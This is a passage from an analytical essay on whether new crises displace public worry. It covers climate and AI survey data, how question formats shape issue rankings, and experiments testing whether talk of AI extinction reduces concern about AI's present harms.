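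In an experiment, researchers can induce the new worry themselves. Ekinci and van Lange (2023), in *Lost in between crises*, recruited 402 Britons in May 2021. About half read a gloomy article about the pandemic and wrote down what worried them most about it. The rest read about the history of doors and wrote about what they would look for when buying one. The first group then rated its anxiety at 47 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 36 for the second group.

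The extra anxiety had no detectable effect on what people were prepared to do about climate change. Participants could promise part of a possible £10 bonus to an environmental charity. The two groups' average promises differed by 5 pence, with a wide margin of error, from 56 pence less to 65 pence more. The groups also hardly differed in their intentions to act in environmentally friendly ways. In a second experiment, with 400 other Britons, the same article did not change their willingness to help refugees.

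Ekinci and van Lange questioned each person after a single text and compared the groups. They did not follow individuals, but random assignment makes up for that. More seriously, they never asked how worried people were about climate change, and a person can worry less and still donate the same amount. After more than a year of the pandemic, one more article about it may also have added little to people's fear of it.

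Other experiments have raised or lowered support for policies, which is even less closely related to worry. In *Credible Threat*, Bostrom, Böhm and colleagues (2020) surveyed 3,203 Americans in April 2020 about climate change and the coronavirus. According to Gregersen and colleagues, people tended to support policies against whichever threat they were focusing on at the time, and Bostrom and colleagues read this as evidence for a finite pool of worry. The finding is at least as good evidence for limited attention.

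Błaszczyk and Dyczek describe an experiment in which Europeans supported climate policies less after a message that mentioned COVID-19 or Russian military aggression than after one about the climate alone. The climate-only message may have increased support, so the difference doesn't show that mentioning the other crises reduced it. In another experiment they cite, the war in Ukraine did not make Germans less willing to support climate action.

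The most suggestive sign of displacement in this literature comes from Japan after the 2011 earthquake and nuclear accident. Gregersen and colleagues cite research in which greater anxiety about nuclear accidents coincided with less anxiety about global warming and about seemingly unrelated hazards such as chemical food additives. The lower anxiety about food additives is notable because climate politics could not explain it. But the fact that these changes coincided is not yet evidence that anyone worried less about one hazard because they worried more about another.

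### The defenders' replies

Defenders of the hypothesis have three main replies to the studies that found little displacement. They can say that people's views on climate change were already fixed, that the questions measured belief more than feeling, or that other events raised climate concern while the crisis lowered it.

The claim that views were fixed is partly true. In *Climate change knowledge is associated with greater worry but less anxiety* (2026), a study that surveyed the same people four times, 87% of the variation in climate worry came from lasting differences between people and only 13% from changes within individuals. Part of that 13% must be random variation in how people answer, so a crisis could have caused little real change.

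Still, answers to questions like these change with events. Rohrer, Brümmer and colleagues (2021), in *Worries across time and age in the German Socio-Economic Panel study*, found that Germans' worries about peace peaked in 2003, the year of the Iraq War, and that worries about immigration rose with the refugee crisis. The same survey recorded the jump in economic worry after Merkel's speech, so it could presumably have recorded a fall in climate worry too.

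The Norwegian results also don't quite fit the reply. If views harden as people become familiar with a subject, older people should have changed least, but they were the ones whose worry fell. Perhaps younger people, who grew up hearing about climate change, hold the more settled views.

This reply also creates a problem for the hypothesis, because Weber used climate change as the main example of a distant danger that people easily stop worrying about when a nearer one appears. If climate change has since become a permanent worry, defenders need a way to tell in advance which worries are permanent. Otherwise they can call a worry permanent whenever a crisis fails to displace it.

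The complaint about belief and feeling is a fair criticism of Evensen and colleagues' study, and they made much the same point themselves. It applies less to the Norwegian and German surveys, which asked people directly how worried or concerned they were. But even these questions may not capture much emotion. *Threat, Worry, and Issue Salience*, an article on measuring these concepts, distinguishes worry, which is more a matter of thinking, from anxiety, a deeper and less useful reaction. It adds that questions about worry may partly measure how important people consider an issue.

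If displacement mainly affects emotion, climate *anxiety* is a better measure for detecting it than climate worry. In the four-survey study, changes within individuals accounted for 23% of the variation in anxiety, compared with 13% for worry. However, average climate anxiety was low, so even strong displacement might produce only a small fall.

The third reply is that other events hid the displacement in Britain. Between Evensen and colleagues' two surveys, there were school climate strikes, protests by the activist group Extinction Rebellion, wildfires in Australia and a new law committing Britain to net-zero emissions. But only 3% of the respondents said that they or a family member had taken part in the strikes, and another 3% in the Extinction Rebellion protests. People who had heard or read about the strikes, the protests or the fires did not change their view of how serious climate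 change is any more than people who hadn't.

Such events seem to have small effects in Germany. According to *Increase in concerns about climate change following climate strikes and civil disobedience*, the probability that a person was concerned about environmental protection rose by 0.9 percentage points in the 14 days after a climate protest. The effect on concern about climate change was slightly larger. Protests of this kind could hide a small fall in climate worry caused by a rise in another worry, but they are unlikely to hide a large one unless their effects lasted and added up.

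This reply applies less to the studies that go beyond averages. In the Norwegian data, an event that made everyone more concerned about the climate would change the constant $a$ but not the slope. The German comparison covered only 40 days, so another event could have affected the result only if it happened at almost the same time as the speech.

### Which replies carry over to AI

The claim that views are already fixed does not apply to AI, so the climate results are a weaker guide here. Most people have heard about climate change for decades, but catastrophic AI risk became a common subject of public debate only in 2023. Evensen and colleagues note that researchers have long known that attitudes become more stable as people grow familiar with a subject. A war or a recession might therefore displace worry about AI catastrophe, even though the pandemic hardly displaced worry about the climate.

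Unstable opinions would also make displacement harder to detect. A person with no settled view of AI might rate her worry at 7 in one survey and 4 in the next for no particular reason. Such changes make the estimate of the slope less precise, though they don't bias it. If changes in AI worry vary twice as widely as changes in climate worry, a panel would need four times as many people for the same precision, or more than 8,000 to match the 2,065 Norwegians.

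The same objection about belief and feeling applies equally to polls about AI. A pollster who asks how likely AI is to cause human extinction is measuring a belief, and someone whose fear of AI had faded during a war would have no reason to change her estimate.

The reply about other events is stronger for AI than for climate change because AI produces so much news. During a six-month war, AI companies will release new models and some of their researchers will probably issue new warnings. If average worry about AI catastrophe stayed level over those months, the war could still have displaced much of it, as the virus displaced climate worry in town A. A rise would not rule out displacement either.

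A panel can't cleanly separate the two effects because AI news doesn't reach everyone equally. People who follow the news closely hear more about both the war and AI, so their two worries may rise together for that reason alone, which would hide a negative slope. Researchers could reduce this problem by also asking people how much news they follow. An experiment would avoid it by giving a random half of the participants an alarming report about a war, then asking everyone how worried they are about AI catastrophe. Experiments with AI headlines have already used this kind of design, but to test whether talk of extinction reduces concern about AI's present harms.

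## Whether the way a question is asked creates the displacement

A survey can show displacement even when nobody has become less worried about anything. This can happen with a limited-choice question, which lets people name only a few issues, but not with a rating question, which asks them to rate each threat separately. Much of the evidence that the public ranks AI low among its concerns comes from limited-choice questions.

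### How a worry drops off a list

Suppose a woman rates her worry about climate change at 7 out of 10, AI at 6 and the economy at 5. When a pollster asks which two issues worry her most, she names climate change and AI. Then companies near her start laying people off, and her worry about the economy rises to 9.

| Issue | Worry before | Worry after | Named before | Named after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
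| Climate change | 7 | 7 | Yes | Yes |
| AI | 6 | 6 | Yes | No |
| The economy | 5 | 9 | No | Yes |
| Total | 18 | 22 | | |

AI has dropped off her list, although she is as worried about it as before. It would have dropped off even if her worry had risen to 6.9. In a country of people like her, the share naming AI would fall from 100% to zero without anyone becoming less worried about it.

When a survey question limits how many issues respondents can choose, those who add a new issue to a full list have to drop another, and they drop the one they rank last. Few people rank AI first, so it will often be the issue they drop. Limited-choice questions will therefore make concern about AI look easier to displace than it is.

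For a whole sample, let $s_i$ be the number of people in every 100 who name issue $i$, $k$ the number of choices each person has, and $u$ the number of choices per 100 people that nobody uses. Then

$$\sum_i s_i + u = 100k.$$

When a survey limits how many issues each person can name, more mentions of one issue must mean fewer mentions of the others or fewer unused choices. If everyone always uses every choice, 10 more mentions of one issue means 10 fewer for the rest combined, regardless of how worried people are about them.

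Eurobarometer, the European survey behind the predator–prey study, lets each person name at most two issues, so issues already compete for a limited number of answers. Marasco and colleagues then expressed each issue as a share of all answers given, so one issue's share can rise only if the combined share of the others falls. Suppose 100 people give 150 answers, 20 of which are the environment. A year later, 30 people who had named only one issue add the economy as their second. The same 20 people still name the environment, but its share has dropped from 13% to 11% because there are now 180 answers.

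Without such a tight limit, several issues can score high at once. Britain's Office for National Statistics found in June that 88% of adults named the cost of living as an important issue facing the country, 78% the health service and 70% the economy (ONS, 2026). Those three issues alone drew 236 answers per 100 people, more than Eurobarometer's question allows for all issues combined.

In 2016, the polling company YouGov asked about the same world problems in both ways. When people could select every problem they thought serious, 70% chose terrorism, 36% climate change and 35% infectious disease. When they had to pick the single most serious one, the figures were 38%, 9% and 2%. Climate change and infectious disease were almost level on the first question, but climate change looked more than four times as important on the second.

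Concern can fall even when people rate each threat separately, so limited places on a list can't explain every decline. Pew Research Center's *International Opinion on Global Threats* (2025), which covers 25 countries, used separate ratings and reports declining concern about climate change and infectious diseases. These declines are real changes in opinion, but they needn't be displacement. The end of the pandemic is enough to explain why people fear disease less.

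### Expecting extinction and naming other issues

The widest gap between the two kinds of answer about AI comes from a poll of 3,008 registered American voters that The Argument, a political magazine, ran between May 29 and June 3, 2026. Jain (2026) reported in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all voters polled thought extinction was likely but did not put AI in their top two. The other figures in the table are calculated from these by subtraction.

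| Share of all voters | AI in top two | AI not in top two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think extinction by AI likely | 2% | 25% | 27% |
| Do not | 4% | 69% | 73% |
| Total | 6% | 94% | 100% |

About 7% of voters who expected extinction put AI in their top two, compared with about 5% of the others. Rounding could move either figure by a few points, but believing that AI will probably end humanity seems to have made people only slightly more likely to name it. Most people who named AI didn't think extinction was likely, so they presumably had something else in mind, such as jobs. A change in the overall 6% would therefore be very weak evidence of a change in fear of extinction.

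The article's title goes too far in saying that these voters "don't care". With a limit of two issues, a voter who ranks AI third counts the same as one who never thinks about it. But the limit isn't the only reason AI does badly. Gizmodo reported in April 2026 that AI ranked 29th of 39 issues for American voters, although it had gained more than any other. An issue in 29th place would also miss a list of five or ten.

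Also, many of the 27% may not have been very worried, since the poll asked them only how likely extinction was. Jain argued that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see AI affecting their own lives. If so, they may have given it a low priority because it worried them little, and the poll can't distinguish that from strong worry that ranked third.

An earlier poll found a similar gap when respondents could pick only one cause. Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organization, surveyed 2,444 American adults in April 2023. Only 4% picked AI as the most likely cause of human extinction, but 22% thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause extinction within 50 years.

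AI also ranks low outside America. The Seismic Foundation, a nonprofit that campaigns for responsible AI, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland in June 2025. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, report that people ranked the use of AI as a smaller problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. They also cite polls in which around 60% of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI, a share that has held steady.

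Another weakness of lists like these is that they treat AI as separate from the problems it might cause. A translator who expects a machine to take her job may choose unemployment, and the pollster will then count her as someone who cares about unemployment instead of AI. Trippenbach and colleagues think this is common, and that people see AI as part of a larger set of pressures on their lives. Futurion (2026), a Swedish think tank that repeated the work with the Seismic Foundation, found that Swedes named war and terrorism, and crime and violence, as the biggest problems in society and expected AI to make both worse.

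The wording of a question can also move AI much higher among people's concerns. In June 2026 the research firm Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* reports that just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, putting it ahead of immigration. The samples differ, but part of the gap between that share and The Argument's 6% probably comes from asking about the coming years, which favors a threat that people expect to grow.

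### Rating the causes of extinction and choosing among them

YouGov has asked Americans about the causes of human extinction in both formats. In April 2023, it asked 1,000 adult citizens how concerned they were about each of nine causes. In August 2025, it asked 1,128 to select up to three causes that were "most likely to cause human extinction" (YouGov, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

| Cause | Very or somewhat concerned, April 2023 | Chosen among up to three, August 2025 |
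|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons or nuclear war | 66% | 55% |
| Pandemic | 53% | 26% |
| Climate change | 52% | 34% |
| AI | 46% | 16% |
| Asteroid | 37% | 22% |
| Alien invasion | 25% | 2% |

AI came fifth both times, and every cause in the table scored lower on the list of three, so the two AI figures alone don't show that 30% of Americans stopped worrying about AI within about two years. The 2023 ratings for all nine causes add up to 418 per 100 people. YouGov found that 17% weren't concerned about any of them, so the other 83% were concerned about five causes each on average, which is more than they could have put on a list of three.

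The limit of three choices doesn't fully explain the difference. In 2025 people made an average of only 2.08 choices each, so many of them could have added AI without removing anything. They left it out because the question asked about the *most likely* causes, and a person can be somewhat concerned about AI without thinking it is one of them.

Ratings have the opposite fault, because people can say that one more threat concerns them without lowering their rating of any other. A quarter of Americans said they were at least somewhat concerned that aliens would wipe out humanity. Before the 2023 poll named any causes, it asked about human extinction in general, and 43% were concerned. Yet 66% were then concerned about extinction by nuclear weapons, which is inconsistent if the first answers were complete. Mentioning a cause seems to bring out concern that people didn't report when asked the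 general question. The AI figure of 46% was at least stable, since an earlier YouGov poll of 20,810 adults that month found the same percentage with different questions leading up to it.

So a rating of 46% probably overstates how many people worry about this regularly, and 16% on a list understates how many worry about it at all. For the finite pool of worry hypothesis, the important figure is the change in a rating when pollsters repeat the question with the same wording. An inflated rating can still show a fall if it is inflated by about the same amount each time.

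### Britain before and after the invasion of Ukraine

YouGov asked adults in Britain to select up to three likely causes of human extinction shortly before Russia invaded Ukraine on February 24, 2022, and again shortly after. It surveyed 1,747 adults on January 21–23 and published the results of a new survey on March 10. *Likelihood of various human extinction events* (Field, 2023) reports a third survey, of 2,076 people, conducted on May 31 and June 1, 2023. Each time, YouGov also asked whether the government should have a contingency plan for each threat, and people could say yes to all of them.

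| | January 2022 | After the invasion | May–June 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Chosen among up to three causes* | | | |
| Nuclear war | 43% | 61% | 55% |
| Climate change | 42% | 41% | 38% |
| AI | 7% | 7% | 17% |
| *Government should have a plan* | | | |
| Nuclear war | 79% | 87% | 88% |
| Climate change | 81% | Little change | 82% |
| AI | 43% | About 44% | 64% |

After the invasion, nuclear war rose by 18 points, and YouGov described all the other causes as effectively unchanged. This seems to refute the idea that a list forces issues to displace one another.

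YouGov (2023) dated the earlier figure for AI, 7%, to "February 2022", but the survey before the invasion took place in January. It also called AI the only cause to have risen in 15 months. That can't be a comparison with January, because nuclear war had risen from 43% to 55% since then. The claim fits a comparison with the survey after the invasion, when nuclear war stood at 61%. AI was therefore at 7% both before the invasion and just after it, and all of its 10-point rise came later.

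Nuclear war could rise so far without visible losses elsewhere because respondents had left many of their choices unused. Each person could name up to three causes, which gives 300 choices per 100 people, but the answers in the January tables from YouGov (2022) add up to only 203. Of the 97 unused choices, 42 belong to the 14% who answered "don't know" and 55 to people who named only one or two causes. Someone who had chosen only climate change and a pandemic in January could add nuclear war in March and keep both. An extra 18 choices would bring the total to 221, still far below 300.

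People who had already used all three choices would have had to drop one to add nuclear war. Based on the totals, they made up between 31% and 58% of the sample. If the people who turned to nuclear war were typical of those who gave an answer, between 6 and 12 of the 18 would have had to drop a choice. If these losses were spread over the other causes in proportion to their size, climate change would fall by about two or three points and AI by at most half a point. Climate change fell by one point, which is within the margin of error, and a half-point fall for AI would be too small to detect.

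The invasion is therefore weak evidence about AI in either direction. Only 7% of Britons had chosen AI before it, so there was little to displace. The question also concerns what people think is *likely*, and a war involving a nuclear power is new information about the likelihood of nuclear war. A person could have revised that estimate without changing how they felt about AI.

The period after the invasion is more informative. Between the second and third surveys, AI gained 10 points on the list while nuclear war lost six and climate change three, which looks like an almost even exchange. But on the question about contingency plans, support for an AI plan rose 20 points over the same period, while support for nuclear and climate plans did not change. Apparently, people who had come to want the government to prepare for AI still wanted it to prepare for the older threats.

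People may want a plan for a risk without being worried about it. YouGov pointed out that in January 2022, 72% of Britons wanted a plan in case the bees died out, though only 16% had chosen this as a likely cause of extinction. Support for a nuclear plan was also so high after the invasion that it could hardly rise, but it could have fallen a long way and did not. Nuclear war may have dropped down the list simply because the war in Ukraine had become more familiar and a few people found AI a more likely cause than before.

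### Whether priority is what matters in politics

Someone who wants laws on AI might reply that none of this matters much, because a voter has only one vote, so an election is a limited-choice question too. If a war pushes AI off people's lists, politicians will feel less pressure to act on AI even if every voter is as worried as before.

Trippenbach and colleagues argue at length that when the public gives an issue low priority, elites and institutions largely decide the policy. In the United States, they expect this to benefit the technology lobby. They therefore advise campaigners to talk about jobs and children. In their test of messages on 1,063 people, those themes had the most potential to mobilize the public, and extinction did worst in every demographic group.

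The American midterm elections of November 2026 fit their description. In Quinnipiac University Poll's September survey, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of respondents were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival. A Reuters/Ipsos poll described in Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) found that most voters wanted new regulations. But shortly before the election, Saad's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (2026) found that voters' top priorities were the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran. PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues* (2026) reported that on election day about four in ten voters called the economy the country's most important issue and about three in ten named the state of democracy, which left at most about three in ten for all other issues combined,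 including AI. A candidate who read only the results on voters' priorities would have had little reason to campaign on AI.

There is also a good case for asking people whether they approve of a policy. Governments act on many matters that hardly any voter would put first, and it helps a politician to know that most people would approve. A worry that people rarely mention can also become a priority very quickly. Jain's example was *Roe v. Wade*, the Supreme Court decision that protected abortion rights until the court overturned it in 2022. Polls had shown that ending *Roe* would be unpopular, but they didn't show how much it would hurt Republicans until it happened. Jain expected something similar with AI, and a colleague feared that it would take a crisis to move the issue up people's lists. A politician who had looked only at the top-two question would be unprepared for such a shift.

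Priority is probably the better guide to what a legislature will do this year, and worry is probably the better guide to how the public would react if something went wrong. The difference also matters after a war or recession ends. If AI has only dropped in priority, it can rise again when the other issue recedes, without anyone having to persuade the public again that the danger is real. If people have become less worried about AI, the end of the crisis may not be enough to restore its priority.

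## Whether talk of AI extinction reduces concern about AI's present harms

Critics have claimed since 2023 that talk of AI extinction distracts from AI's present harms, usually without explaining how. The best-known example is *Nature*'s June 2023 editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. The editorial argued that the image of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race one another and investors to fund AI companies, while weakening the case for regulating those companies. It also complained that a narrow group of executives and technologists was dominating the debate. Both complaints could be right even if readers stayed as worried about present harms, such as biased software, as they were before.

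Alex Hanna, a sociologist of AI, and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, come closer to a claim about attention in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They list harms that AI already does, including wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography and discrimination in housing. They accuse corporate AI labs of steering regulators toward imaginary scenarios, and urge both regulators and the public not to fall for it. Bender was still making the argument in May 2026, when Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* reported her comments to the BBC. *AI and the falling sky*, a scholarly version of the argument, says that extinction grabs headlines and so diverts attention from questions such as who shares in AI's benefits.

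The computer scientist Blake Richards and three co-authors give the fullest account of how the distraction would happen, in Noema. They argue that people and institutions have limited attention and resources. A government passes only so many laws a year, researchers can study only so many risks, and funders have to choose. People also take cues from one another about what to attend to, so public discussion centers on a few subjects. If extinction becomes one of them, less time and money will be left to address surveillance, biased decisions and lost jobs. Richards has also argued that a politician leaves a briefing on AI remembering only a few items, and that extinction is sure to be one of them, in place of a problem like biased mortgage software.

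Richards and co-authors think talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms, but that attention to present harms does not hinder work on extinction. A limit on attention doesn't imply this asymmetry, because if the two subjects compete, time spent on biased software also leaves less time for extinction. Their reasons for the asymmetry are instead that they consider extinction very unlikely, think a danger so extreme can distort priorities anyway, and expect work on known problems, such as manipulation by AI, to help prevent extinction as well.

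### Why limited attention is not enough

The argument that talk of AI extinction reduces concern about AI's present harms depends on three premises: attention is limited, the two subjects compete for the same attention, and a subject that loses attention also receives less concern or action. Everyone's attention is limited, but the other two premises are more plausible for a parliament than for a newspaper reader.

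| Premise | For a newspaper reader | For a parliament |
|---|---|---|
| Attention is limited | True, since a day has only so many hours | True, since it can pass only so many laws |
| Extinction and present harms draw on the same share | Doubtful, since the time could come from sports news | Plausible, since the same committee may handle both |
| Less attention means less concern or action | Doubtful, at least over a few months | Largely true, since a bill that nobody debates won't pass |

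If attention is limited, more attention to extinction means less attention to something else, but not necessarily to AI's present harms. Suppose a newspaper of fixed length runs ten extra stories about AI extinction in a year, replacing four stories about AI's present harms and six about sports. The extinction stories also interest readers in AI, so the editors replace five more sports stories with stories about biased software and lost jobs. Coverage of present harms has then risen by one story.

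More generally, let $d$ be the number of stories about present harms that each extra extinction story displaces, and $s$ the number that it prompts. If $E$ and $P$ are the numbers of stories about extinction and present harms, then

$$\Delta P = (s - d)\,\Delta E.$$

The distraction claim requires $d$ to be larger than $s$. This is an empirical question, and the answer could differ between newspapers, voters and governments. On Swedish television, more coverage of one environmental problem coincided with more coverage of the others, which suggests that $s$ can be larger than $d$ when journalists see subjects as connected.

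In *Big bang, low bar*, Huw Price replies to the *Nature* editorial that people can care about both kinds of risk. Price accepts that time and money are finite, but thinks this favors dealing with the two together. Any system for regulating AI has to cover both, and decisions made now will limit later choices. Price's main argument for paying attention to extinction is that the worse a possible disaster is, the more improbable it has to be before people can safely ignore it. As a crude upper limit on acceptable risk, Price suggests the record of commercial aviation, about one serious accident per 10 million flights.

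This is a good argument for giving extinction some attention, but it doesn't show that doing so has no downside. Richards and co-authors could answer with their example of an asteroid strike, which could also end humanity but gets relatively little government money. Price thinks the comparison with remote dangers fails because the probabilities experts give for an AI disaster are far from tiny.

The two sides therefore disagree mostly about how likely extinction is. Even if two people agree completely about how attention works, one who puts the chance of extinction at one in a million will see almost any time spent on it as a distraction, while one who puts it at one in ten will find that view absurd.

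### Signs of distraction in laws, searches and grants

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* examines whether each effect that critics blame on talk of extinction exists, whether the talk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harms. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than talk of extinction. Politicians have also acted on present harms. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills about deepfakes and other fake content, and vetoed a bill about catastrophic risk.

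According to the same article, frightening the public would probably not be a sensible strategy for AI companies, since frightened people tend to want more regulation. Some technology executives, including Nick Clegg when he was Meta's president of global affairs, have made the distraction claim themselves. The article concludes that the claim is largely unsupported, but that there may be some trade-offs. Removing biased material from training data, for instance, might do little to prevent a loss of control. The article is not entirely independent of the dispute, since one of its seven authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause in giant AI experiments in 2023.

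Part of its evidence comes from an analysis from late 2023 that looked for signs of distraction from present harms in the months after extinction became a common subject. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023, covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. Groups that work on present harms were still raising money. In August 2023, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, a three-year grant of $1.33 million, compared with a five-year grant of $0.57 million in 2021. Prominent critics of AI's present harms gained Twitter followers faster than before.

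The strongest sign of distraction in that analysis came from the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. Three of its four roundtables on risks dealt with subjects related to catastrophe, and only one with democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organizers replied that other international bodies were already working on present harms.

The analysis also estimated how Google searches for various subjects changed with searches for extinction risk, after allowing for general interest in AI. When searches for extinction risk rose by one standard deviation, searches for "copyright" fell by 0.3 and searches for "AI ethics" fell by 0.1. Searches for "algorithmic bias" rose by 0.2, which could be chance, while searches for the Algorithmic Justice League rose by 0.3 and for Emily Bender by 0.4. The small fall for "AI ethics" matters more than the fall for "copyright", because most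 copyright searches have nothing to do with AI and "AI ethics" is close to what the critics fear people will neglect. The estimates would be wrong if anything else affected both kinds of search, which is very likely in a year with so much news about AI.

The fast growth of interest in AI as a whole weakens all of these comparisons, because concern about present harms could have risen and still been lower than it would have been without talk of extinction. The foundations may also have chosen their grants months before announcing them.

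The 2025 AI summit in Paris offers another possible test. Brookings described policymakers there as moving away from existential risk, and approved of this because resources were limited. If talk of extinction had been taking attention from present harms, the shift should have returned some of it, but nobody seems to have measured whether it did.

*From Paperclips to Bombs* analyzed posts on LessWrong, an online forum with a long-standing concern about AI catastrophe. After ChatGPT came out, the discussion moved toward more tangible risks, as one would expect if attention is limited. But most individual posters wrote about the whole range of risks, so the forum had not split into camps that each cared about only one kind. Members of such a forum are hardly typical, though, and most people who worry about AI never write about it.

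Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton and a well-known critic of exaggerated claims about AI, has said he was wrong about the distraction argument. He thinks talk of extinction has distracted neither individuals nor the coalitions that influence policy from AI's present harms. In his view, people who work on AI safety and people who work on AI ethics have helped each other several times since 2023, despite being generally unwilling to cooperate.

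### Three experiments with AI headlines

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the claim on individuals in three online experiments in 2024, with a total of 10,800 participants. They preregistered the experiments, recording their hypotheses and methods in advance. Study 1, on February 1, had 3,000 American participants. Study 2, on May 21, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3, on June 13, had 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part more than once.

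In each study, three groups each read five headlines with short opening texts. One group's headlines presented AI as a threat to human existence, another's covered immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, and the third's covered AI's benefits. A control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* to keep the style consistent across groups.

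Participants then rated what AI might do. In Study 1 the main question was about *capability*, or how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" a problem. Hoes and Gilardi realized that answers might mix up how probable a problem is with how serious it is, so in Study 2 they asked about the two separately. *Likelihood* was the chance that the problem would happen within ten years, and *impact* was how significant it would be if it did. Study 3 included all three measures.

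The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the ratings. $P$ is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. The adjusted $P$ allows for the number of tests. The researchers preregistered 69 hypotheses, and three or four would look significant by chance at the usual 5% level.

| Rating | Study and scale | Effect of extinction headlines | $P$ | Adjusted $P$ |
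|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential risks | Study 1, 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 | Below 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1–5 | +0.25 | Below 0.01 | 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability of causing present harms | Study 1, 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 | Below 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | Study 2, 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
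| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | Study 2, 1–10 | −0.42 | Below 0.01 | 0.051 |
| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

As intended, people who read the headlines thought AI more capable of causing a catastrophe. Six of the seven estimates for present harms are also positive, though only one of the six remains significant after the adjustment. On the five-point scale, ratings of AI's ability to cause present harms rose about two-thirds as much as ratings for existential risks in Study 1, and about half as much in Study 3.

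If anything, this looks more like worry spreading than being displaced. That is not very surprising, since someone who learns a new reason to fear AI has no obvious reason to drop the old ones. Alternatively, a reader who has just learned that AI might be powerful enough to end humanity may simply infer that it is powerful enough to spread misinformation, without feeling any more afraid.

### The fall in Study 2

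One result does fit the distraction claim. In Study 2, people who had read the extinction headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference was clearly significant before the adjustment but narrowly missed the 5% level after it. Hoes and Gilardi called their findings on impact mixed because Study 3 found a small rise instead.

A critic could fairly object to the adjustment. It keeps researchers from reporting chance results as effects by making effects harder to establish. When the researchers conclude that there is no consistent effect, the stricter test makes that conclusion easier to reach, so the unadjusted result should also be given some weight.

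The two estimates are further apart than chance would usually put them, though chance may still be the explanation. Half the participants in Study 2 were British and none in Study 3 were, but this is unlikely to account for the whole difference. If the Americans in Study 2 had responded like those in Study 3, with a rise of 0.11, the Britons' ratings would have had to fall by 0.95 to produce an average fall of 0.42. That would be more than twice as large as any other effect in the table. Another difference is that participants in Study 2 rated one randomly chosen statement about present harms, while those in Study 3 rated all of them.

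Together, the two studies suggest at most a small fall in concern about present harms. The simple average of −0.42 and +0.11 is about −0.15, which is not significant by a rough calculation from the published $P$ values.

The fall may also reflect how people use a rating scale. Suppose a woman would normally rate the impact of biased hiring software at 8. After five headlines about the end of humanity, she may save the top of the scale for extinction and give the software a 7. She could still be just as angry about the software and just as willing to sign a petition against it.

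The impact scale also has a more serious problem. In Study 3, people rated the impact of existential risks about the same as the impact of present harms and even of AI's benefits, though anyone who took the question literally should have rated human extinction far higher. Perhaps they gave everything a high score, or rated extinction lower because they did not believe it would happen. Either possibility makes a change of 0.42 on this scale hard to interpret.

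In Study 2, the same headlines also made present harms seem *more* likely, by 0.36 points. If a person's concern depends on likelihood multiplied by impact, this increase nearly cancels the 0.42-point drop in perceived impact. Someone who would have rated both at 7 would go from 7 × 7 = 49 to 7.36 × 6.58 = 48.4. Citing either result without the other would be a mistake.

### How much the headline experiments can rule out

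Finding no effect is good evidence that there is none only if the study was precise enough to detect one. Study 3 was fairly precise. Its $P$ values imply 95% confidence intervals of about −0.2 to +0.4 for the change in the perceived impact of present harms, and about −0.2 to +0.3 for the change in their perceived likelihood. An immediate fall of more than 0.2 points is therefore unlikely among Americans like those in the study. A 0.2-point fall is about 2% of the scale's range, slightly less than the falls in climate concern that British researchers disagreed about.

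But the critics are worried about the effect of years of speeches, interviews and newspaper stories, not of five headlines. If each reading lowered concern by 0.02 points and the effects added up, fifty readings would lower it by a whole point, yet no study of this size would detect the effect of one. The effects of reading a headline usually fade, so they probably would not add up this neatly, but nobody questioned the participants again weeks later to check.

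By 2024 many of the participants, including those in the control group, must also have read about AI and extinction. The experiments measured the effect of reading a little more. If the heavy publicity in spring 2023 had distracted people from AI's present harms, it would have distracted the control group too, and comparing the groups would not have shown it.

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, studied a longer exposure. They surveyed people at Harvard before and after an hour-long event about the danger of superintelligent AI. Nate Soares, who co-wrote a book arguing that such an AI would kill everyone, gave a short talk, and Greg Kestin then put counterarguments to him. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the average estimate of the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. It rose by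 12 percentage points among those who knew little about the subject and by 3 among those who had heard a great deal about it. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it.

That average rise is about 6% of the scale, close to the rise that five headlines produced on the five-point capability question. The comparison is loose, since the questions differed and the Harvard audience had chosen to attend and was already alarmed. Kestin and Soares had no control group, and one of them was the speaker. They also did not ask about present harms, so their survey can't show whether the audience cared less about biased software afterward. Adding a question or two about that at similar events would take little effort.

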